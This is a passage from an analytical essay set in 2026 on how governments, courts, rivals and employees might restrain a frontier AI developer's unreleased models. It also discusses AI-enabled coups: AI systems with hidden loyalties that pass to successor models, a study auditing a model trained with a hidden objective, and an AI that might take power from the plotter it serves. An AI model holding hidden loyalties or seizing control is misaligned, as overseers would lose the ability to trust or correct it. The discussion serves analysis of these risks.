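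Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said that Anthropic had refused to fix a serious weakness. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, which somewhat supports his account. But Anthropic was given an order rather than a request. Officials may well have had a real security concern and also been quicker to compel a company they disliked.

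### Whether staff could keep using the models

Anthropic's American staff could still use both models under the order. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review analysis of the order's text, explains that the order applied only to foreign persons, which excludes US citizens and lawful residents. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, but the letter of 26 June, which Reddie quotes, let them use Mythos 5 again several days before the public got Fable back.

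Anthropic announced that it had cut off customers and users, but did not say whether its American employees kept their access. They were legally allowed to, and the company had good reason to let them, if only because it needed to build and test the new filter.

So a check on release can widen the model access gap. Counting the weeks when the public had lost Fable raised Brinton's seven-month average for the gap from 5 points to 5.4. For an 18-day shutdown to raise the average that much, the gap must have been nearly five points wider than usual during those days, or about double its normal size. This is a rough estimate, and it assumes that staff kept their access.

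The order probably slowed some research. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. But the controls apply based on a person's nationality, regardless of what they use the model for. An American employee could have used Mythos 5 to design its successor, or to plan a lobbying campaign, without a licence.

Export law is therefore a poor way to restrain a private lead. Its coverage of customers is doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review, because someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's parameters. Rozenshtein thinks export law most clearly covers the parameters themselves, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign staff. Export law gives the government no basis for restricting an American's use of the model at work.

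### Dependence and slow adoption

Governments may hesitate to punish a company whose products they need. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, but in June federal agencies were among the first users to regain access to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. An agency that defends government networks would not want to go without it while others had something similar.

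Anthropic depended on the government too. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to go public. Investors would have worried about a company whose best product the government could switch off at any time. Anthropic made nearly all the promises in the settlement, which suggests that it had the weaker position.

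As more of the economy comes to rely on AI, governments could become less free to carry out threats against AI developers, for fear of causing a crash. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, counts only three companies that matter at the frontier. With the largest cloud companies spending $700 billion on the build-out, he doubts that the market could withstand a government order for even one or two of the three to stop releasing more capable models.

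Officials also need good AI to keep up with the companies they oversee. Without it, the regulator in the invented consultation could hardly have reviewed the developer's comments on time. But agencies usually have to check a new service's security before they can use it. Rasser credits FedRAMP, a federal approval scheme for cloud services, with speeding up adoption by giving agencies a standard authorisation they could reuse. Political decisions can also reverse adoption quickly, as when Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models.

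Faster adoption deepens the dependence that Stix and colleagues warn about. An agency would be harder to pressure if it used several companies' models and kept enough staff who could work without them, but it would also pay more and get less out of each model.

### What courts can do

A court can force a company to hand over internal documents, so lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can learn about a private model. But someone has to sue first, which is hard when nobody outside the company knows enough about the model.

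Court challenges may take time even when plaintiffs know exactly what they object to. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the export order on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised it. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, so the court had little time to affect it. Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's March designation was still going on in mid-June. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but a plaintiff normally has to show that serious harm is imminent, and a gradual gain in political influence would rarely meet that test.

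On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

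Unlike the export order, a ruling for the plaintiffs would directly restrict what the companies do internally. Such a ruling seems unlikely, because a judge would have to decide that building a product its makers call dangerous is an unfair business practice, then halt much of an industry. The companies would certainly appeal. The case could still be useful if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents about unreleased models.

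### Response times

The table gives some actual times for detection (*D*) and action (*A*) in the timing condition.

| Step | Time | Part of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| New York incident report | 72 hours | *D* |
| California incident report | 15 days after discovery | *D* |
| California summary of internal-use risks | Up to 3 months on the standard schedule | *D* |
| Export order, from Amazon's warning to the letter | About 1 day | *A* |
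| RAISE Act, from final signature to taking effect | 9 months | *A* |
| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | *A* |
| Illinois audits, from signature to the first audit year | About 17 months | *A* |

An emergency order can be hundreds of times faster than a new law. Suppose officials learn about a worrying use of a private model after three months. If they can act within a day, *D* + *A* is still about three months, but if they have to pass a law like SB 53 first, it is 15 months. In the invented starting case, the developer needs five months to gain the power it wants, so the emergency order would come about two months before that point and the law about ten months after it.

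However, the government acted quickly in June because Anthropic had already released Fable, so Amazon's researchers could test it and report a specific weakness. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using an early model of the same class for months. If the company had kept the new models to itself, Amazon could not have found the weakness, and officials might have had no reason to write the letter.

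The detection times in the table are also best cases. They apply only to the dangers that the state laws cover, and developers decide what goes into the summaries. A private model that helps a company gain influence lawfully would not trigger any deadline in either law.

### How much coercive power is worth without information

The June case supports Paul Christiano's view that force would favour the government over a dominant company. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, obeyed the order within hours, even though it thought the order was mistaken and legal scholars doubted that it was lawful. A government can also send police to a developer's offices or cut off electricity to its data centres, and it does not need a better model than the company's to do any of this.

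At present the US government has plenty of power to stop a frontier developer but very little information about when it should. Officials need a reason to act, and they need to know what to stop. If they ordered a developer to stop using a particular model for AI research, for example, it would be hard to tell from outside the data centre whether the developer had obeyed. Shutting down the whole data centre would solve that problem, but few governments would do it on a suspicion, especially if their own agencies and much of the economy relied on the company.

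Governments outside the United States can see and stop less. Some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. The European Commission can fine an American developer or restrict its sales in Europe, but it cannot stop the developer's staff from using a model in California. Restricting sales would also leave European customers further behind those staff.

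More information would also make the US government's power easier to abuse. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but says the process should be transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked him what evidence he had relied on and whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary framework.

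An administration could also threaten another shutdown to get early access to a private model for its own political purposes, or to make a developer drop its objections to domestic surveillance. The company might find it hard to refuse. The officials responsible for restraining the company's private lead would then benefit from that lead and have a reason to keep it private.

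## Whether rivals can keep up

A rival developer has no legal power over the leader, but it gives the leader's customers, including governments, an alternative. The Pentagon took less of a risk in blacklisting Anthropic because other companies also sold frontier models.

Rivals also show outsiders what is possible. If OpenAI demonstrates a new ability, officials have a reason to ask Anthropic whether it has an unreleased model that can do the same, and OpenAI's engineers can help them judge the answer. Officials could also use a rival's model to find and fix many of the weaknesses in government computers before a developer with a similarly skilled private model tried to break in.

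All of this depends on the rival being close behind. Officials using a much weaker model would miss some weaknesses that the leader's model could find, and customers would lose a lot by switching to it.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals often make the same discoveries independently because researchers at different companies start from the same earlier work. They make a discovery faster once they know it is possible. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained its first reasoning model, released in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one about four months later. If a developer never releases a model, rivals cannot test it to learn what is possible, although they may still learn from any results the developer announces.

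Rivals can learn from a developer's published research and from its former staff, whether or not the model is on sale. Frontier developers now publish little about their best training methods, but it is harder to stop staff from moving to a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. A company can limit what departing staff are able to pass on by telling only a small team how the model works.

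Distillation stops working when only the developer's staff can use a model, because rivals cannot train on its answers. If US officials are right that Chinese companies rely on distillation, those companies would have the most to lose from a developer's decision to stop releasing models. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, treats distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios.

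A rival could still steal an unreleased model's parameters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing the unprotected model's biological capabilities, for example by stealing its parameters. Anthropic did not think such attackers were making this a priority. A thief would also need enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

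A developer that keeps its model private blocks the cheapest way to copy it and somewhat slows independent discovery. Rivals can still poach its staff, and a hostile state can try to steal the model.

### How close the public models are

The leading companies' public models are very close in capability. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the basis for Anthropic's AECI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind on 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that just over a week later OpenAI's newest model was level with it at the top of the index.

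Meta also reached the frontier in October with a closed model, Muse Wonder, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. With Meta, at least four companies have competitive models, though their ranking changes with almost every release.

Open-weight models are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI compares open and closed models on its own index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes a similar comparison for hacking skills. The table gives their results.

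| Open-weight models | Gap behind the best public closed models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China (3 December 2026) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, from the United States (3 December 2026) | 177 days |
| Average of the best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, from China (cybersecurity only) | 6–7 months |

The gap for Kimi was 64 days when its parameters came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Any single figure for the gap therefore depends partly on the date of measurement.

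The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on material like the public questions, in which case the shorter estimates understate the gap. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months over the whole history of open models.

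A model that is half a year behind the frontier can still find ways to attack a major browser. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users, and it worked out how to exploit the flaws they were meant to repair. In an offline test, it broke into six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, though the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Defenders could presumably use the same skill to learn which fixes are most urgent.

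All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If Anthropic's internal models are still about two months ahead of its public ones, Kimi is about five months behind the models Anthropic's staff use, rather than three, and Amazon Ergo is about eight months behind them. Raschka also notes that companies' private models may have reached the scores he uses sooner than their public models did.

The extra two months could decide whether a rival catches up in time. In the hypothetical starting case, the developer needed five months to succeed. A rival three months behind would catch up well before then, but one five months behind would catch up just as the developer succeeded.

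Public scores could understate or overstate the gap between the leading closed developers. OpenAI and Anthropic may be tied on public scores while one has an internal model several months ahead of anything the other has. Or both may have much stronger private models that are just as close to each other. Outsiders can't tell which from the scores. Even a constant lag in months would leave rivals further behind in capability if progress sped up, as the formula for the gap shows.

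### What past technology races can support

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at earlier races between countries, including those to build nuclear weapons and to reach space. The runner-up usually succeeded within a few years of the winner, and sometimes much sooner.

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
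| Putting a satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Sending a person into space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under a month |

These cases make it unwise to assume that the leader in an important technology will have it alone for decades. They also show that even a long lead may not bring lasting dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own.

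These precedents are much less useful for predicting how far behind an AI developer's rivals will be. There are only a few, and all were contests between governments that could spend enormous sums to catch up. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project also shortened the four-year gap between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. Above all, having the bomb first did not speed up American research, whereas an AI developer might be able to use its AI to build better AI faster. A four-year gap would be extremely long in AI today, and even the four-month gap between the first satellites is about twice the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models.

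### Who will have the chips

Rivals need computing power both to train a competitive model and to run enough copies of it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Anthropic and OpenAI each started 2026 with around 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by electricity use, and will each end the year with more than 5. Together they are taking about 30% of the capacity added in 2026, and he projects 40% to 50% for 2027. If the trend continues, he expects them to control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028, partly because they will own or rent so many of the newest and most efficient chips.

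A leading developer can stay ahead by outbidding its rivals for computing capacity. That capacity typically costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, by Dylan Patel's estimate, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. A company with a worse model earns less from the same chips and may make more by renting them out. SpaceX, which has its own AI division, has rented computing power to both Anthropic and Google at high prices. Renting to the leader brings a rival income but also helps the leader pull further ahead.

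The forecast is far from certain. Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if the two companies kept tripling their capacity. Together they would have about 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, out of a world total of just over 200. Dylan Patel called that "a very aggressive goal". The companies would have to buy 70% to 80% of the capacity added that year, and he wasn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell them that much. Local opposition to data centres could also raise costs.

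Keeping the best models private would also work against the trend. A company that sells only its older models will earn less from each megawatt as competitors catch up with those models, so it will find it harder to outbid them for new chips. A developer might therefore have to choose between a larger model access gap now and more computing power later. Hoarding a model for years would be quite costly, but doing so for six months might cost little, especially if the model improved the company's research enough to make up for the lost sales.

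So far, a shortage of chips has not kept rivals far behind. Dylan Patel says most leading Chinese developers have 100 to 200 megawatts of computing capacity each, so Anthropic will have at least 25 times as much by the end of the year. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, from one of those developers, is about three months behind the best public models. One reason is that a single training run needs only a fraction of a large company's capacity. Patel estimates that the first stage of training Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Anthropic uses most of the rest of its capacity for experiments and serving customers.

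The difference would matter more if AI agents did most of the research. A Chinese developer could then train a model as good as Anthropic's and still fall behind again, because it would have far fewer chips for running the model and testing its ideas. China as a whole is also short of chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Dylan Patel expects China's chip production to rise sharply from 2028, which may be too late to matter if AI research speeds up before then.

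### Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 for AI research

A leader can also slow its rivals by restricting how they use its public model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed on page 13 of the system card that it was restricting requests for help with building frontier language models. These included requests to design AI chips or write the software that spreads a training run across many machines. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported.

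Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which linked the restriction to recent models' ability to speed up their own development. Many AI researchers were furious, mainly about the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the disclosure "appalling". A researcher who got a bad answer would have had no way of knowing whether Fable had failed or Anthropic had interfered. In the worst case, a rival might have built weeks of work on advice that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

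Anthropic backed down the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, as quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic would now send flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Software developers who connect to Fable directly would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic rewrote the system card on 11 June to match. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert welcomed the change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

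Anthropic made the restriction visible but did not remove it. In the revised system card, it says it is worried about speeding up AI development in general, and about helping developers whose models are as risky as its own but whose safeguards may be weaker. It also says its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The spokesperson said the restriction was also meant to stop America's adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

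All three reasons are plausible, but the restriction fits the commercial one best. A rule meant for careless developers would presumably exempt a rival whose safeguards were as good as Anthropic's, and this one did not. If the concern were the overall pace of AI development, the rule would also apply to Anthropic's own research, but the same system card describes staff using Mythos 5, which has the same parameters as Fable, to investigate a new way of steering models. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed reversing the rule so that it bound only the leading lab.

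Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to Anthropic making the decision at all. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he writes that a company that controls access to the frontier can come to see itself as the technology's governor. Anthropic could reply that every company decides what to sell and that it has no duty to help its competitors. That is a good answer while customers can buy something comparable elsewhere, but it would be much weaker if Anthropic had the only model that could do the work.

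The restriction probably did not hold the strongest rivals back much. OpenAI has its own models for AI research and was level with Anthropic again by November. Smaller groups probably lost more, because a university laboratory, for example, has no private frontier model to use instead. Anthropic says the filters are narrow and should not affect most AI research, but Dylan Patel complains that he cannot use the public model to make AI systems run more efficiently.

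### Whether open weights spread power

Developers cannot enforce limits like those on Fable 5 in an open-weight model, but Amodei doubts that open weights do much to spread power. In a post on X, he argues that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, and that open weights "simply shift the concentration somewhat" to whoever has the most chips. He says this means mainly the frontier developers, and perhaps the hardware companies.

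Amodei is right that publishing a model's parameters would not let rivals compete on equal terms. Suppose a company and a university download the same model. The company has enough chips to run a million copies and the university has enough to run a hundred, so the company can do ten thousand times as much research with it.

Open weights are more useful for other purposes. Dylan Patel says the owner of a single rack of modern chips can download Kimi, offer it online and make a profit. Customers who dislike a frontier developer's prices or conditions can then go elsewhere. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge even when few customers switch. A campaign group also needs very few chips to draft a reply to a developer's lobbying, and the persuasion experiments showed that even a small open-weight model could be trained to persuade people well.

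The chips are also spread among more companies than the best models are. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX all have a great many, and hundreds of smaller companies rent them out. If open weights moved power from two developers to a dozen owners of data centres, it would still be very concentrated, but one company would find it harder to act alone.

Konwinski accepts that publishing models is not enough. He wants a "research commons", in which scientists from universities and industry would share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He admits the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but thinks scarcity might lead its researchers to ideas those companies overlook. Amodei prefers rules like California's SB 53, which put the heaviest duties on the leaders and spare smaller competitors. The limits on Fable 5 fit poorly with that approach because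 they applied to small challengers as well as large ones.

Both sides also depend on someone continuing to publish good models. Meta kept its best model, Muse Wonder, closed and published the parameters of a different one three days later. A company can stop giving away its best models at any time if it expects to lose money by doing so, and people who relied on it would have only the older ones. Political support could disappear too. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

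### Whether a few leaders would restrain each other

Amodei has forecast that the market will settle at three or four providers. But *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, depending on whether frontier AI stays expensive to build and whether customers come to see different companies' models as interchangeable. In one, costs fall sharply, many companies catch up, and AI models become more like generic medicines. In another, each new generation needs more money and computing power than the last, and only the largest technology companies can compete.

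Three or four providers would be enough to give customers a choice, and they might also expose each other's misconduct. If one developer secretly used its private model to interfere in an election, the others would have the skills to recognise what it had done and a commercial reason to make it public.

Developers of closed models would have much less reason to object to a policy that benefited them all, such as tighter scrutiny of competing open-weight models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". He would get little help from OpenAI or Anthropic in keeping that access. But the two companies do not always act together, and they split over the Massachusetts bill.

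The companies could also keep their best models private without agreeing to do so. If those models are worth more for research than as products, no company has a reason to release first, and each can wait while watching the others wait. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on such a policy, but US law generally lets them reach the same decision separately.

The result would be a small group of developers close to each other in capabilities and far ahead of everyone else. No company would have a long lead over its rivals, so none would meet the timing condition. Regulators, universities and voters would still face companies whose AI was much better than their own. Competition would protect them only from actions that at least one company in the group wanted to stop.

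Rivalry can also make it harder for a developer to restrain itself. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic has said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, but that Anthropic would not pause alone because the "least cautious" developers could then catch up. A close competitor limits how much power a leader can gain, but also gives the leader a reason to build its next model as fast as it can.

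### Rival states

A foreign government might try to stop a leading developer even if it could not catch up. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a state saw a rival nearing dominance through AI, it would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, perhaps by attacking its data centres. They expect this threat to deter states from racing for dominance, and they call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

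A rival government's threat to attack the developer's data centres would be credible in some ways. Data centres are large, easy to find and hard to defend, and a government that believed its survival was at stake might accept a serious risk of war. But although a nuclear power can detect a missile launch within minutes, China would find it much harder to tell that software in an American data centre had begun to improve itself quickly, unless it had spies inside the company. It could attack too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. The developer could also spread its work over many sites, so that destroying one would only slow it down.

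Even if deterrence worked, it would address only part of the problem. The Chinese government might risk a war to prevent an American company or government from dominating the world, but it would be very unlikely to do so to prevent either from weakening a regulator in California. The danger of foreign theft and sabotage would also give the US government a reason to help the developer guard its model more closely, which would make it harder for rivals and the public to find out what the company was doing with it.

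## What happens when AI replaces people who could refuse

A developer's own staff can restrain it too. A large company can do little without the cooperation of many people, any of whom can object, leak, strike or resign. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. The same year, leaks to reporters revealed Dragonfly, a censored search engine Google was developing for China, and the company later dropped it.

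Governments depend on people in the same way. Forethought points out that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Some of them may refuse an illegal or plainly wrong order, and a leader who expects them to refuse may never give it. This check is easy to overlook because it works mostly by deterring leaders.

People can check those in power by refusing to work for them, and AI could remove that check by doing the work instead. That would probably happen first inside an AI developer, since research is the work its models already do best.

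### How many people a plan needs

In an invented example, a chief executive wants to run a secret and improper campaign against the officials behind a new rule. With human staff, 30 people would have to know enough to expose it. With obedient AI agents, five would be enough. If each person has the same chance *p* of telling an outsider, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people tells is

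1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| People who know (invented case) | Each has a 2% chance of telling | Each has a 0.5% chance of telling |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.8% | 78% |
| 30 | 45% | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | 2% |

The bottom row probably overstates the executive's risk, because real people influence each other and an executive who needs only five helpers can pick the five he trusts most. In the timing condition, having fewer insiders lengthens *D*, the time others need to detect what is happening. It may also shorten *P*, the time the developer needs to gain power, because nobody has to spend weeks winning over reluctant colleagues.

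Threats to resign also carry less weight when a company can replace departing engineers with AI agents. Stix and colleagues add that a developer could train its AI systems not to strike, leaving labour movements with little bargaining power. But AI has not yet taken over the essential parts of frontier research, so a walkout by a hundred key staff would still badly hurt any leading company.

A state would take longer to automate, because someone would have to put AI into ministries, police forces and armies. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders the whole executive branch to adopt AI systems and demands that they put his directives first. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the work continues without them. Replacing officials with such AI would be most serious in bodies that restrain the government, such as electoral commissions. A government that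 raised most of its revenue by taxing AI companies would also depend less on its citizens' taxes, as some oil-rich governments do now, and might feel less need to keep citizens content.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In Forethought's report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three things that could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a state.

A company could end up with a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to a single leader even if nobody is planning a coup. For example, a company might replace its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers might ask for ethical limits as well, but management might successfully argue that these would slow the work. Whoever directs the system can later use it to do things that are unethical but legal.

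An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or ministry that uses it while actually serving someone else. Davidson and his co-authors think that person is most likely to be an executive at a leading AI company. Because each model helps to build the next, a loyalty hidden in one could pass to its successors, and eventually to systems that a government buys.

The last, exclusive access to powerful capabilities, most resembles a frontier developer's private lead. The report predicts that access will narrow within companies as well as between them. A company may restrict its most dangerous model to a few employees for good safety reasons, but the chief executive can demand an exemption, perhaps claiming that monitoring slows his work or creates legal risk. Once AI does most of the research, human researchers also lose their reason for having access.

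Exclusive access to advanced AI and hidden loyalties in AI systems can reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the best research model could use it to hide a loyalty in an AI system that auditors with weaker models would miss. That system could then perform badly for everyone except the person it secretly serves, making that person's access even more exclusive.

Open loyalties, hidden loyalties and exclusive access all depend on AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, such as military planning and hacking. When the report came out in April 2025, AI was far from that level. The unreleased models of late 2026 are much closer in mathematics and hacking, but even Mills's sources said they fell short of surpassing people in virtually every field. Open and hidden loyalties also matter much less until governments and armies rely on AI for important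 work, while exclusive access can matter before then.

### An executive with a private model

Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the next model before anyone else. They have an ordinary reason to keep the group small, since a leak would help competitors. Some of them may intend to abuse the model from the start, or they may begin with harmless tasks and gradually use it more for their own ends. An executive who abuses a company's resources today usually needs help from other people, who leave a paper trail. This group could have the model do the work instead, including writing persuasive material and planning complicated schemes. Eventually the group might be able to challenge an elected government.

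The first part of this scenario is easy to believe, since companies already limit early access to new models and people given a powerful tool do find new uses for it. It is much less certain that pursuing personal aims this way would grow into a threat to democracy. The scenario moves quickly from one to the other, and the evidence on persuasion and election spending gives little reason to think that the steps between would be easy.

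The point about paper trails is also weaker than it looks, because AI agents run on company servers that can record every instruction and reply. A scheme that used them could leave a fuller record than a few office conversations would. Forethought recommends that companies keep such logs and review them for patterns, because a single session planning a coup may look like ordinary lobbying. The logs are useful only if the executive cannot switch them off and someone outside his circle reads them.

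### Why a secret project might tell the president

Kokotajlo argues in an essay for the AI Futures Project that a group like this would involve the government rather than hide from it, even if its leaders were plotting to take power. If they hid the project from the president and an employee exposed them, the White House might shut it down. If they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and that they needed help keeping it from China, he would be their partner and would see the employee as a traitor.

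The White House could also help the project tighten its security and discredit anyone who talked. Kokotajlo doubts that other parts of the government could shut down the project without the president's approval. The president would not have the expertise to judge whether the AI was safe, and he would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them could leak. A few dozen people would check whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The company's security staff might use the AI to identify employees likely to leak.

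Kokotajlo does not assume that these people are villains. They might worry that if they gave up power they would be tried for earlier reckless decisions, and ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

Events in 2026 support only part of this. The companies tell officials about new models early and talk about keeping the models from China. But Anthropic's contact with the White House did not make the president its partner. His administration blacklisted the company in March and restricted its models in June. A developer that involves a president in its project also gives him the chance to take control of it.

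Kokotajlo probably also underrates the rest of the government. Congress can summon executives and demand documents, and from January the Democrats will control it while a Republican is president. A president hiding a project has to worry about Congress, the courts and the next election. These checks are slow, though, and members of Congress have to know there is something to ask about. Kokotajlo expects secrecy about AI to fail as it did for the Manhattan Project, with the Chinese government finding out while the American public does not.

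### Would the AI obey, and would it be enough?

An AI workforce might refuse to help a leader seize power illegally. Governments would have good reason to demand systems that put the law above any leader, and a model that reliably did so could be harder to corrupt than a human workforce because it can't be bribed or threatened. But thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses. A general who wants a coup has to win over many officers, each with their own doubts, while someone who finds an argument that persuades one copy can use it on all of them.

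It is also hard to say exactly what the AI should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the law is on their side. Forethought doubts that armies would want weapons that decide such questions themselves, since a system able to refuse an illegal order might also refuse a lawful one. Much of what a developer could do to gain influence, such as lobbying, is legal, so a model that refused only illegal requests would still help with it.

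Hidden loyalty is hard to create today. Forethought says that the deception researchers have trained into models is basic and easy to discover, and that the technical work would be hard to hide from colleagues. In a 2025 experiment that Forethought cites as a starting point, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could use the model only as a customer would, did not. Auditors therefore have a fair chance if they can examine the model and its training data, but a company's leaders may decide whether they get that access. If AI did the training work itself, there would also be fewer colleagues who might notice.

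A model trained to follow instructions will obey whoever is entitled to give them, so a leader with that authority doesn't need to make it secretly loyal. If the training fails, a coup leader's AI may have goals of its own. Forethought thinks his coup might still succeed for a while, until the AI took power from him. That risk should deter a careful plotter unless he is sure the training worked.

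Armed forces and the public are a much stronger obstacle. The United States has more than a million people on active military duty, and no developer has anything that could defeat them. Most of the report's routes to a coup by force require either an army that already relies on autonomous weapons or factories that could build a private army. The army would not have to be fully automated, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other units from intervening. But in those cases, the people in the other units chose to stand aside. As long as most soldiers are human and the economy needs human workers who can strike, it is very unlikely that a company could seize a large democracy by force.

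To delay a regulation or become a ministry's only source of advice, a developer needs lawyers, lobbyists and analysts rather than soldiers, and AI can do the work of these professionals much sooner. People's ability to refuse to help may therefore stop limiting ordinary political influence long before it stops limiting coups.

Leaks are also likely for now, as the number of people who talked to Mills suggests. But somebody has to act on a leak, and those sources mostly described a worry about safety, which they could see from their own jobs. They would be much less likely to learn of a plan known to five people.

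### What protects an employee who speaks up

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk also applies to them. SB 53 would not protect a policy analyst who discovered that executives were using a private model to outmanoeuvre a regulator. An older California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but using a model this way may not be illegal.

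Neither law generally protects someone who goes to a journalist or an outside researcher. California's legislature could widen the protections with another bill, but Congress could override SB 53 with a national law. The super PAC network Leading the Future wants a national law that would override state AI rules in general.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The limits of these protections became a practical matter on October 1, 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that a week later the three published a letter to the company's safety bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI answered the letter the next day.

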